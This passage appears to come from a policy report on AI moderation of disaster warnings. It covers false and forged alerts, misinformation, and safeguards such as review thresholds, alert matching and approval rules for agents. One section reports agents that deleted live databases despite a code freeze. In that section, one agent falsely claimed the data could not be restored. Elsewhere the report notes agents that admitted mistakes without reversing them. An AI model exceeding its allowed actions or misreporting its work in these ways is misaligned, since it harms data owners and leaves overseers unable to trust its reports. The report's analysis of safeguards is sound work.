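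To test whether an exception for evacuation notices works, a platform would have to run the same posts through its AI moderator with and without the exception and compare the decisions. The model's explanations are a poor substitute for this test, since they may mention the exception even when the model removes the post.

### When human moderators disagree

All these tests compare results with a correct answer, but experienced moderators sometimes disagree about what it is. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million approvals and removals from 24 Reddit communities over five years. About one in seven of these actions were part of a case in which moderators, human or automated, had made conflicting decisions.

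In most of the disputed cases, a bot acted first and a person took the last action. About 95% of the bots' first actions in these cases were removals, and people usually restored the content. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word matched "tren", a fragment from its filter for transgender topics. The communities had volunteered to publish their logs, and many were political or controversial, so the dispute rate may be different in other communities. The data also end in November 2022, before language models became common in moderation.

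Spam was a smaller share of disputed cases than of undisputed ones. Alipour and colleagues suggest that most communities' spam filters were fairly accurate. This result is encouraging, but it is not strong evidence that hazard warnings were safe from wrongful removal, because moderators can dispute a removal only if they notice it, and they may not look closely at posts that a filter has marked as spam.

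The researchers then asked six language models, including GPT-5 Mini, to judge a balanced sample of comments. They scored the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and would be about 0.5 for random guessing on this sample. Llama 70B, the best performer overall, scored 0.61 on cases that people had settled without dispute, 0.59 on cases that involved a bot in the dispute, and about 0.51 on cases that human moderators had disputed. A language model might therefore catch some of a keyword filter's mistakes but remain unreliable on cases that divide people.

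Moderators might well disagree about an evacuation post that names the right zone but exaggerates the danger, or one that was accurate two hours ago but is now outdated. An experiment with disaster messages would therefore need several people to judge such posts, preferably including someone who has managed an evacuation.

### The missing test with disaster messages

No published experiment appears to have measured how often AI moderators remove genuine disaster warnings. Existing collections of disaster messages serve other purposes. *RESPONSE* (2025) tests the quality of models' advice in disasters, such as how to protect people near a wildfire from smoke. *CrisiText* (2025) is designed to train models to write better warnings. It contains more than 100,000 warning messages for 13 kinds of emergency and over 300,000 deliberately flawed versions.

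*CrisiText* could supply many test messages with little effort. But its messages are synthetic, so they lack the posting histories, links and hurried wording that get real volunteers flagged by moderation systems. A better test would start with evacuation orders from many past fires and collect the posts that agencies, reporters and volunteers published about them. It would pair these with real spam that was equally urgent and repetitive, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by approving everything.

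The researchers could then compare four moderators: a classifier, a language model given only the post and the policy, the same model with the official alert attached, and an agent that had to find the alert on its own. If the model did well with the alert attached but the agent did badly, the problem would be finding the alert. If both did badly, the problem would be how they used it. The researchers could also change one feature at a time, such as how often the account posts, whether it belongs to an agency, or whether the county has issued its alert yet.

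The test would have to be large because even a low removal rate matters. If a moderator wrongly removes none of *n* independent posts, the highest removal rate *r* that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test of 300 posts finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 posts. These would also have to come from many fires, because posts about one fire share links and phrases, so a single fault could remove them all.

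Researchers should record what the moderator did and how long the effects lasted. Sending a hazard warning to a reviewer who restores it in two minutes is a much smaller failure than blocking a county's website for a day.

### Agents that deleted data or interrupted services

Benchmarks run on copies of websites, where a wrong decision harms nobody. Companies have also given agents access to live systems, usually for programming. In each of three incidents from 2025 and 2026, an agent deleted something important using access it already had.

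#### Replit, July 2025

A programming agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, while he was trying it out. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and SFist (2025) reports that he had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still had access to the database, so those instructions were the database's main protection.

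The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). A false statement like that can prolong an interruption because the owner may stop trying to recover the data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions and developed a planning-only mode for the agent. Masad also promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. None of these three accounts includes how long the data was unavailable.

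In screenshots Lemkin shared, the agent explained the deletion by saying it had "panicked". This is weak evidence about the cause, since language models can produce plausible but false explanations of their behaviour. Replit's fixes are more informative because they address the access that made the deletion possible.

#### Amazon, December 2025

Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers their spending, was interrupted in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

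Amazon disputes that account of the cause. A spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters, but Amazon attributed it to "user error", specifically a role with the wrong access settings. It argued that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

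The two accounts are compatible, because the agent chose that day to make a deletion that the permissions allowed. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that it saw a need for more than corrected settings.

Amazon said that the incident affected one service in one region, which GeekWire places in mainland China, and that no customers had asked about it. Employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another Amazon tool. Amazon denies that any second event affected its cloud business.

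#### PocketOS, April 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had misused an access token that allowed far more than the task required.

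Crane also blamed Railway, the company that hosted the database. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that Railway's system let a single command delete the backups along with the data. The deletion took nine seconds and caused more than 30 hours of disruption. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that some rental businesses effectively had to stop operating, though PocketOS eventually recovered the data.

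#### What the incidents mean for warnings

None of these agents moderated social media, so the incidents don't show how often a moderation agent would delete a warning. They also don't show that agents are more dangerous than people with the same access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To check that, researchers would need to know how many changes agents and people each make to live systems, and how many go wrong.

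The incidents show how a small task can lead to a large deletion. During a wildfire, a platform might ask an agent to clear duplicate posts from one group. If the agent could also disable accounts and block websites, a mistake could silence both the county and the volunteers copying its orders. Restoring everything within 13 hours might be acceptable for a tool that tracks cloud spending, but the roughly nine hours that west Altadena waited for its evacuation order in January 2025 was already far too long.

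## False and forged warnings

If a platform left up every post that looks like a warning, it would stop deleting genuine warnings but would also leave up false ones. Officials send some false warnings by mistake. Others come from attackers who break into official systems, or from people who invent a threat or misread the news.

### Mistakes by alerting authorities

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii, a state of about 1.4 million people, carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile that ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". The state's emergency agency said on social media 13 minutes later that there was no missile, but took 38 minutes to send a correction by phone alert and broadcast, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

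Hawaii officials first said that someone running a routine test had hit the live missile alert button, according to MPR News' *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency* (2018). But the FCC's investigators concluded that the employee had believed the attack was real, McGinnis (2018) told senators in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*. The recording that started the drill included the word "exercise" three times, but also the text of a live alert. Nobody else on duty made the same mistake, so requiring a second person's approval would have prevented the false alert.

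The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert. Local officials also believed they needed federal approval to cancel one, according to Risk Frontiers, an Australian company that studies disasters. Carriers and broadcasters could not stop the message because they have no discretion to question an official alert. Most broadcasters passed it on within seconds.

McGinnis described "widespread panic", and MPR News reported students running across a university campus and parents huddling with their children in bathtubs. But when DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents for *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, most respondents said they had looked for more information instead of taking shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk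 Communication and Social Media Reactions*, found similar behaviour in 5,880 original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction, many of which asked whether the threat was real. Twitter users are not typical of the public, and people who were sheltering may not have been tweeting, but the survey results were consistent with the tweets.

Checking was the right response that morning, but it would have been dangerous in a real attack. A missile would have arrived within 12 to 15 minutes, about as long as the agency took to post its first correction.

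For the next 25 minutes, people depended on social media and the news for that correction. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress, had also tweeted that the alert was an error, and 16% of the survey's respondents said they saw and shared her tweet. A moderation system that always ranked official alerts above users' posts might have deleted her tweet because it contradicted a phone alert that the state had not yet corrected.

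#### The county-wide alert in Los Angeles

At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire in West Hills but alerted nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), from Garcia's office, attributes the mistake to software from Genasys, the county's supplier. The software failed to upload the map polygon for the target area and did not warn staff that the alert would go to the whole county without it. According to Los Angeles County, Genasys suspected a network disruption but could not reproduce the error, so the underlying cause remains uncertain.

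Staff cancelled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. That was much faster than in Hawaii, but cancelling an alert does not help people who have already read it. LAist's *LA County has some answers* reports that many recipients probably could not open the link for details.

Unwanted alerts then kept arriving. One woke people across the county at 4:24 a.m., and officials took nearly three hours to acknowledge that it was an error. Kofsky (2025) obtained more than 200 pages of county records for *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*. The records show that staff did not know where the alerts were coming from. "We didn't send anything out. Promise," one coordinator texted a colleague. The emergency office eventually wrote to a general FCC mailbox for help.

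The county first gave the same explanation as Husker and colleagues, that equipment had stored alerts during power cuts. Garcia's report rejects this and attributes the problem to overloaded networks, alerts that stayed active for too long and a lack of unique identifiers, which presumably made it harder for phones to detect repeats. Whichever explanation is right, the county now puts the date and time in its messages so that people can recognise old ones.

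Software can also send a false alert without human involvement. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near the California–Nevada border that never happened. People hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, received notifications, according to *False Earthquake Alert* (2025) from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office. Earthquake warnings have to go out within seconds, so there is no time for a second person to approve them.

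### Do people ignore the next alert?

Los Angeles County called its errors a "serious breach of public trust" and asked people not to turn off their alerts. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro also argue in *False alerts — like the one sent during the Greater Los Angeles wildfires* that such alerts can undermine trust. But Husker and colleagues found in their survey that the mistaken county-wide alert had little effect on trust in phone alerts.

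A newspaper report republished by ArcaMax described residents so shaken by the errors that they decided they could not rely on the government at all. Both this report and the survey can be right, because a few people may lose all trust while the average barely changes. The newspaper was also describing a whole night of mistaken alerts, whereas the survey's finding concerns only the message on 9 January.

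The Hawaiian evidence is also mixed. One resident told MPR News that he "would have to think twice" before acting on another alert. Murthy and colleagues found tweets expressing mistrust of the authorities only after the correction. They sorted the tweets by theme, and their results do not show how common that mistrust was. Some of DeYoung's respondents no longer trusted their local government to handle an emergency, but they expected to trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning. DeYoung said that research on other disasters generally finds that false alarms don't lead people to disregard later warnings.

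A simple formula shows why the type of hazard might matter. If someone has received *t* genuine alerts and *f* false ones, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next is genuine as

(*t* + 1) / (*t* + *f* + 2).

For someone who has received ten genuine alerts, one false alarm lowers the estimated chance that the next alert is genuine from 92% to 85%, and five lower it to 65%. For a hazard with no earlier alerts, such as a missile attack, a single false alarm lowers it from 50% to 33%. People don't calculate trust this way, but the formula fits the pattern in Hawaii, where residents had received real tsunami warnings. It also suggests that a volunteer with a long record of accurate posts can make an occasional mistake without losing most readers.

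The evidence supports tolerating an occasional false alarm if someone corrects it quickly, but not frequent ones, because people may turn alerts off, as many Texans have. A survey about trust could miss people who still believe the alerts but have silenced them, so a better test would be to count how many phones had alerts turned off before and after a false alarm.

False alarms can also make officials more hesitant to issue warnings. Hawaii's false missile alert, for example, left officials wary of using sirens. The state then required two people to send an alert, which is sensible for a missile warning at a state agency with staff on duty. But during the Camp Fire, Butte County had only one trained person free to send evacuation alerts, and a two-person rule could have stopped all of them.

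### Hijacked and imitated official sources

Early on 20 June 2026, phones in seven Brazilian states and the Federal District received forged civil defence alerts. Some mentioned "misanthropy" and an "alien attack". According to IstoÉ's *Alertas Falsos Defesa Civil* (2026), the civil defence agency estimated that 30 million people had received them, about three times as many as in Los Angeles. Brasil 247's *Falso alerta da Defesa Civil alcançou cerca de 30 milhões de pessoas* (2026) reported that the federal police and the telecoms regulator had opened investigations.

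Sputnik Brasil, a Russian state news outlet, reported in *Contas da Defesa Civil do Pará são usadas em disparos de alertas* (2026) that the attackers used accounts belonging to the civil defence agency of Pará, a northern state. If so, checking the sender's identity would not have caught the forgery, because the accounts were genuine. Checking the target area might have, since the alerts went to six capitals, at least five of them outside Pará. IBTimes UK reported in *Alien Invasion Phone Alert Hoax Exposes Emergency System Hack* (2026) that the FCC was about to vote on fixing the same weakness in American phone alerts.

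Few people would flee because of a false warning about aliens, but an attacker with the same access could have sent a believable evacuation order. Any platform that automatically promoted official alerts would have spread that order further.

Intruders set off all 156 of Dallas's outdoor sirens on a Friday night in April 2017. The sirens sounded on and off from 11:42 p.m., and officials had shut down the system by 1:17 a.m., according to AP's *Dallas Emergency Siren System Hacked*. Many residents called 911 in response, and it received about 4,400 calls between 11:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than four times the usual hourly rate. Callers waited up to six minutes, so the false alarm also delayed help for people with real emergencies.

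Dallas had to disable its sirens entirely to silence them, and the head of its emergency office hoped to restore them by Sunday. The city still had other ways to warn people, but it had no sirens in a month when tornadoes are common in Texas. FEMA also accepted a loss of warning capability in 2025 when it cut off counties that used the hacked CodeRED software.

Attackers have also hijacked the equipment that carries programmes from radio studios to transmitters. Several stations in Texas and Virginia broadcast fake emergency tones and obscene language, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*. Radio Ink's *FCC Issues Cybersecurity Warning After Houston Barix Hack* (2025) reported that a Houston station restored its normal programming within the hour. The FCC advised stations to change default passwords and put the devices behind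 firewalls.

Imitating an agency is easier than breaking into one. After the Los Angeles fires, scammers bought social media advertisements impersonating federal aid agencies to steal survivors' personal information, according to Imran Ahmed, who heads a campaign group against online hate and misinformation. He is quoted in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Extreme Weather* (2025) as saying that county officials told him this. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but it describes an obvious way to abuse a moderation exemption for posts that merely look official.

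### Rumours and fabricated content

In July 2025, Ahmed's group published a study of 300 popular posts with false or misleading claims about extreme weather, 100 each from Meta's platforms, X and YouTube. The posts dated from April 2023 to April 2025 and had 221 million views in total. On Meta's platforms, 98% of the posts had neither a fact-check nor a correction written by other users, compared with 99% on X and 100% on YouTube.

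The researchers took these posts from prominent climate change deniers listed by DeSmog, a journalism site. They searched the deniers' posts for words such as "hurricane" and "wildfire", ranked the results by likes, and used an AI tool to help find false claims. Two researchers then had to agree on each post and link it to an independent fact-check, so the individual judgements are probably sound. The sample shows how platforms treated some of the most popular falsehoods from people known for spreading them, but it does not measure how common falsehoods were. It probably also misses posts that the platforms had already removed.

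The group's claim that conspiracy theories spread "faster than life-saving alerts" goes beyond this evidence, because the published method counts views and labels and does not measure speed. The group also reported that false claims by the broadcaster Alex Jones during the Los Angeles fires received more views on X than FEMA, the *Los Angeles Times* and ten other news outlets and agencies combined. But his audience could have been anywhere, while the people who needed to evacuate were in one county and could get official alerts without using X.

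The group's announcement includes no response from the platforms. The platforms could have argued that a missing label does not prove inaction, since they can also show a post to fewer people. That defence would be more convincing with figures on how much they had reduced each post's reach, because 221 million views is a lot for posts with restricted reach.

A broader sample suggests falsehoods are a small minority of disaster posts, at least on Reddit. *Beyond Truth Discovery* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) used two existing collections in which 694 of 12,301 posts about hurricanes (5.6%) and 471 of 9,456 about wildfires (5.0%) carried a "false information" label. Reddit's volunteer moderators may have removed other false posts before anyone collected them, so the shares could be higher elsewhere.

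Yao and colleagues also separated how believable a claim was from how much harm it would do if people believed it. A false report that a hurricane had flooded Disney World was believable but mostly harmless. A rumour that survivors would have to repay $750 in federal aid was believable and harmful, because it could stop people from applying. Given examples of human ratings, GPT-5.1 matched the majority view on believability for 91% of claims but on harm for only 72%. A platform that used a similar model to remove only dangerous rumours could therefore expect many disputed decisions.

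The researchers' fact-checking agent did better. Human reviewers agreed with it on 98–99% of the claims it had called false. But every post had already been labelled false, and the agent could search for fact-checks written after the event. It would find much less in the first hour of a fire, when a true report might have no more support than a rumour.

#### The predicted blackout of November 2026

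In November 2026, TikTok videos warned of a 90-day national blackout starting on the 17th, the day of the nationwide broadcast alert test. The test followed several large technology outages and a halt to all US flights. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) describes how people treated these unrelated events as signs of a coming catastrophe. One widely shared video used altered footage from 9 November to make it seem that President Trump had announced the blackout. The account that posted it also promoted cryptocurrency.

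The authorities had announced the test in September, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact debunked the video on 16 November. FEMA wrote on Facebook that there was "no secret emergency happening here", and Vice President JD Vance told people not to rush to stockpile food and water. The rumours clearly worried officials, but their concern does not show how many people believed them. Joseph Uscinski, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, told Watford that most such theories "die on the vine" and that viral posts are not evidence of a change in public opinion.

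The blackout video predicted a nationwide disaster. People didn't need it within minutes to escape, as they might need a volunteer's evacuation update, so a platform could have taken an hour to check it with little risk. FEMA's denial and the video were both about an emergency and the same test, so a simple filter that looked only for those topics could have removed both.

### Early reports

There is less time to check local reports from a fire. GovTech reported that Henry Stern, a California state senator, told a hearing he had evacuated his family because of information on Watch Duty, which he found more reliable than the phone alerts. In west Altadena, people reported that houses were burning about four hours before the county ordered the area to evacuate. A platform that required official confirmation before allowing those posts would have hidden the most useful information residents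 had.

Some early reports of a fire are wrong, and following them can be dangerous. A post that wrongly says a road is open could send drivers towards the fire, and one that names the wrong street could fill an escape route with people who did not need to leave. Other residents can correct such a post if they see it in time, but they may be driving, asleep or without a signal. Accurate reports can be hard to tell from mistaken ones at first, because both may have one author, no photograph and no official source.

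## Safeguards for AI moderation and agents with takedown powers

During a fire, a platform often has to decide what to do with a warning before anyone can confirm it. Deleting a true warning could leave people in danger, and leaving up a false one could send them the wrong way. A platform can't always avoid both mistakes, but it can decide in advance how sure it needs to be before deleting a warning, and make its mistakes quick to reverse.

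### How sure to be before deleting a warning

The threshold rule for deleting ordinary posts also works for warnings, with C_silence as the harm of deleting a true warning and C_false as the harm of leaving up a false one. If the platform can only delete the post or leave it alone, it should delete only when

P(false) > C_silence / (C_silence + C_false).

*Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with proving the general rule for setting a decision threshold from the relative harm of each kind of error. If silencing a true warning does 50 times as much harm as leaving up a false one, a moderation system should remove a warning only when the probability that it is false exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. Nobody has measured that ratio for evacuation posts, but halving it to 25 lowers the threshold only to about 96%.

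Posts that tell people they are safe need a lower threshold for removal than warnings do, because a false report that a road is open or an evacuation is over could kill someone who believes it. If leaving up a false post of this kind is 50 times as harmful as deleting a true one, removal is justified once the chance that the post is false exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A platform therefore has to separate warnings from reassurances before it applies either threshold.

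*Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) tested the same formula on software for detecting vandalism in Wikipedia edits. The best threshold was consistently higher than the formula's. When a false alarm counted more than 30 times as much as a missed case, the best threshold was 1, so the software should never have acted alone. Models have improved a lot since then, but a score of 0.98 still doesn't mean the model is right 98% of the time. A platform would need to compare scores with what turned out to be true in past fires.

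*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) suggests that automated decisions should be at least as precise as human ones. That minimum may be too low for warnings. Suppose deleting a real warning does 50 times as much harm as leaving a false one up. If a platform deletes 100 warnings and 91 are false, it prevents 91 units of harm but causes 450 by deleting the nine real ones.

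### What a quick human check changes

A platform can also refer a decision to a human reviewer. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) weighs the expected harm from an automatic decision against the reviewer's time and the harm from the reviewer's mistakes.

To apply this to warnings, we set the harm of leaving up a false one at 1 and the harm of deleting a true one at 50. We assume that a reviewer decides in five minutes, is right 95% of the time and costs 0.1 on the same scale, and that a mistake lasting only those five minutes does 4% of its full harm. The table gives the expected harm of each choice, including the cost of any review.

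| Chance that the warning is false | Leave up, no check | Leave up during check | Hide during check | Delete, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.34 | 2.32 | 25.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 5.00 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

With these numbers, the platform should leave a post alone if the chance that it is false is below about 75%. From 75% to 98%, it should ask a reviewer to check the post and keep it visible during the review. It should hide the post during the review only above 98%, and delete it without review only above about 99.7%.

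The speed of review matters a great deal, because hiding a true warning for six hours while it awaits review would do nearly as much harm as deleting it. The reviewer's pay matters less. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives the cost above which human review stops being worthwhile. In the 90% row that cost is 0.58, so review would still be worthwhile at more than five times the assumed cost.

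For example, a volunteer might hear a fire commander ask for the evacuation of Zone 12 at 4:02 p.m., when the county will not send its alert until 4:20. She posts the news with a link to a fire map and shares the post to 12 neighbourhood groups. Because the post is repeated and the link is unfamiliar, the platform's model estimates a 90% chance that the warning is false. A filter that deletes posts at 90% would remove all 13 copies. Under the rule above, the platform leaves them up and sends one to a reviewer.

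### Matching posts with official alerts

Human review is easier, and often unnecessary, if software can compare the post with official alerts. In the United States, a platform could get these from the IPAWS feed. FEMA's *All-Hazards Information Feed* explains that access is free, users can filter alerts by area and event type, and they may distribute the alerts on social media.

The software would first check each alert's digital signature. According to the FCC, the sender's software reduces the message to a short "fingerprint," which it encrypts with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it.

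Next, the software would save its own copy of the alert, because the feed drops each alert after 30 minutes at most and an evacuation order can last all night. It would keep the copy until the alert expired and apply any updates or cancellations. When a spam filter flagged a post, the software would compare its hazard, zone, instructions and time with the alerts in force. If they matched, the filter could no longer delete the post for being repetitive or carrying an unfamiliar link. If the post named the wrong zone, it would go to a reviewer.

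This would protect a post based on what it tells people, regardless of who wrote it. A list of trusted accounts leaves out volunteers and private services such as NERV, and it continues to protect an official account after someone has hijacked it.

Platforms already have some experience with official feeds. Google tells developers that its Public Alerts service was built to show CAP alerts in Search and Maps based on users' locations and searches. That service displays the authorities' own messages. Platforms would have to go further to use those messages to protect other people's posts, and Meta does not mention this in its announcements about AI moderation.

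Signature checks will probably rarely reject a genuine alert. In the 2023 national test, 23 of 20,682 broadcasters and other participants, or about one in 900, reported problems with the signature, according to the FCC. The software should also check that the sender is responsible for the area the alert covers, to catch alerts forged through a hijacked agency account, as reportedly happened in Brazil.

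The volunteer's post has no alert to match until 4:20. During those 18 minutes, the lack of an alert is weak evidence about whether she is right. The software should treat her post as more credible if a fire-weather warning is active or the zone next door is under an order.

### Labels that change with the alert

While the reviewer checks the post, the platform could add a label such as "The county has not yet issued an alert for this zone", with a link to the official map. After 4:20, the label could give the time and area of the county's order. When the county lifts the order, the platform could update the label on all 13 copies so that readers would know the evacuation notice is out of date.

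In June 2026 the FCC proposed giving each phone alert a single identification number on all networks. Each carrier currently assigns its own number, and the FCC found that this can make phones display the same alert twice when they move between carriers. One carrier uses different numbers on different generations of its network, which may have caused some of the duplicate alerts in Los Angeles in 2025. Platforms could attach the shared number to matching posts, making it easier to find every copy when an update arrived.

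Labels could also do harm. Someone who reads that the county has not issued an alert may wait for one before leaving. Researchers should test the wording on people who have to decide whether to leave, because a label that seems neutral to its writers might delay an evacuation.

In 2019 Facebook opened a local alerts tool to emergency agencies after a trial with 350 of them, according to Axios' *Facebook launches alerts for local first responders* (2019). Agencies could mark an urgent post as an alert, and Facebook would show it to more people in the affected area. The Daily Herald reported that agencies could set each alert's type, duration and area, and that another company would verify them.

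The volunteer could not have used Facebook's alert tool. Pages with access could send only one alert a day, plus five more during a crisis, because Facebook wanted to avoid tiring users. A page might use up all six in one afternoon during a tornado outbreak.

### An automatic stop

At 4:10, a separate security filter wrongly flags the fire map's web address as malicious and starts deleting every post that links to it, including the volunteer's. Reviewing the posts one at a time would be too slow, because the same error affects them all.

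A sudden rise in deletions where an official alert is in force would trigger an automatic stop. Suppose a platform normally deletes 0.5% of posts that link to official pages or fire maps, and people in the county publish 400 such posts an hour. That would normally mean two deletions an hour. Chance alone would produce eight or more in only about one hour in 900, so eight is a reasonable trigger. A filter that deleted all of these posts would reach it in just over a minute. The software should use the share of posts deleted, because a fire increases the number of posts and would otherwise set off the stop by itself.

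In the example, the National Weather Service has a fire-weather warning in force, which is enough to arm the stop even though there is no evacuation alert yet. The stop pauses automatic deletion of hazard posts in that area that are flagged for spam or suspicious links, and it calls an engineer. Rules against child abuse material and other serious crimes still apply. The pause ends after half an hour unless a person extends it, which limits how much spammers can gain by deliberately triggering it.

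This safeguard is only a proposal. A platform could test it cheaply by running it on records of past fires and counting how many real faults it would have stopped and how much spam it would have let through.

### Reviewers within minutes, and a number to call

Posts can be reviewed within minutes only if enough people are on duty. If 120 posts an hour need review and each takes two minutes on average, four reviewers can only just keep up and have no spare time to clear the backlog after a burst of posts. With a fifth reviewer, the average wait is about a minute, and with a sixth, about 17 seconds. These figures come from a standard queueing formula that assumes posts arrive at random and some take longer to review than others. Reviewing identical copies together would reduce the load.

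Platforms usually send human reviewers only the posts that score between two thresholds. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) argues that this can waste reviewers' time, because a post that looks fairly safe on average may belong to a type whose harm varies widely. Evacuation notices are one such type, since most are correct but a few could be dangerous. Reviewing one therefore tells the platform much more than reviewing a borderline joke.

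The person reviewing the volunteer's post can check fire cameras, the weather service's warnings and what other people in the area are posting. Reviewers should not routinely phone the county to confirm posts, because its staff are busy writing the alert. Calls should mainly go from the county to the platform. When a platform disables an official account, the county needs a number where it can immediately reach someone who can restore the account without passing the request on.

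FEMA offers alerting authorities a similar service for IPAWS, with a support line that someone answers day and night, according to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities*. A platform would have to guard against impostors, perhaps by calling the agency back on a number it registered before the emergency.

### Restoring everything a mistake affected

At 4:17 the engineer confirms that the fire map is safe. The platform then has to restore the volunteer's original post, the 12 copies and everyone else's links, take the address off its list of malicious sites, and remove the posts from the records it uses to recognise repeated spam. Otherwise its software might delete them again.

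The volunteer may also have received a strike or a posting limit because of the mistake. If either penalty remains, she could lose her account during the next fire over posts that broke no rule. Anyone who saw a message that the site was dangerous should get a correction, since the county may link to the same map in its phone alert.

To make this possible, the platform would record which decision caused each later action, so that reversing the first decision also reverses the rest. Meta restored much of the *Kansas Reflector*'s material within seven hours in 2024, so large restorations are possible, but it refused to correct its false security warnings. A platform should also confirm from an ordinary user's account that a post is visible again, because some agents in the MIRAGE tests admitted a mistake without reversing it.

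The posts are back by 4:20, when the county sends its alert for Zone 12. The software matches them with the alert and closes the spam case.

### Limits on what an agent can do alone

Some takedowns are too damaging to leave to one decision. While the engineer is still checking the map, the platform's AI agent asks permission to block the map's entire website. The approver refuses because a fire-weather warning is in force and hundreds of people nearby are sharing the link.

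On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents, according to Crowell's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want people to keep approving high-impact actions and want strict limits on agents' access. For a platform, high-impact actions should include blocking a website, disabling an official account and changing posting limits. Changing posting limits can look like routine administration, but it can block posts from every weather office at once.

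An approval rule works only if the agent can't get around it. Amazon's agent Kiro usually needed approval from two people, but in December 2025 it inherited wider permissions from its operator, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026), which relays the Financial Times' reporting. An agent that couldn't block websites itself would be safer. It would send each request to a separate program, which would block the site only after a person had approved that request.

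The approver also needs independent evidence. Someone who reads only the agent's explanation will tend to repeat its mistakes, especially since agents sometimes describe pages they never opened. A second copy of the same model would probably make many of the same errors. People who approve hundreds of requests a day soon stop reading them.

One person should be able to restore a post or an account alone. A wrongly restored post can come down again in a few minutes, whereas waiting for a second approver during a fire could dangerously prolong the time people go without warnings.

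### Rollouts, drills and published figures

The guidance also recommends deploying agents gradually. A platform might first have a new model judge old posts without acting on them, then let it moderate 1% of current posts, and expand its use only if the results are good. Meta already compares its new AI systems with experienced reviewers before it uses them.

Gradual deployment on its own could easily miss a problem with warnings. If the model handles 1% of posts, people would have to publish about 300,000 warnings before it had processed the 3,000 needed to show an error rate below one in 1,000. The platform should therefore test the model on posts from past fires first. It should also avoid installing a new version in an area under a fire-weather warning.

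Drills can reveal faults that tests of a single model miss. In the 2021 national broadcast test, for example, six of the stations that receive national alerts directly from FEMA had audio problems, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the 2023 test, 23% of participants used outdated equipment or software, and they had the lowest rates of receiving the test and passing it on.

A platform could hold a drill with a county twice a year. The county would publish a clearly marked test order, and volunteers would share it in their groups. The platform would count the posts its software removed, and the county would call the platform's emergency number and time how long it took to restore them. Part of the drill should take place on a private copy of the platform, so that nobody mistakes a realistic test order for a real one.

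Afterwards, and after every real evacuation, the platform should publish the share of hazard posts it removed and how long it took to restore them. It should count posts from the hour before the official alert, so that early reports like the volunteer's are included. It also has to report posts it never restored, because the median restoration time can hide them. If a platform removes 12 posts and restores only ten, all within six minutes, the median will still be six minutes or less.

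### Objections to protecting warnings

Protecting posts that match official alerts could help an attacker who forges an alert. The design limits the damage because it only blocks automatic deletion. It doesn't push matching posts to more people, and reviewers can still remove them. An attacker who has already sent a false order to every phone in a city gains relatively little from copies on Facebook. If the authority cancels the forged alert, the platform can label or remove every copy.

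A more political concern is that the platform would favour government speech. Officials can be wrong, and a government could call a protest an emergency to protect its own account of events. The platform should therefore limit the protection to physical hazards, and never treat a post as false merely because it contradicts an official alert. During Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, users who contradicted the alert were right. The protection should also cover residents who copy an official order to criticise it.

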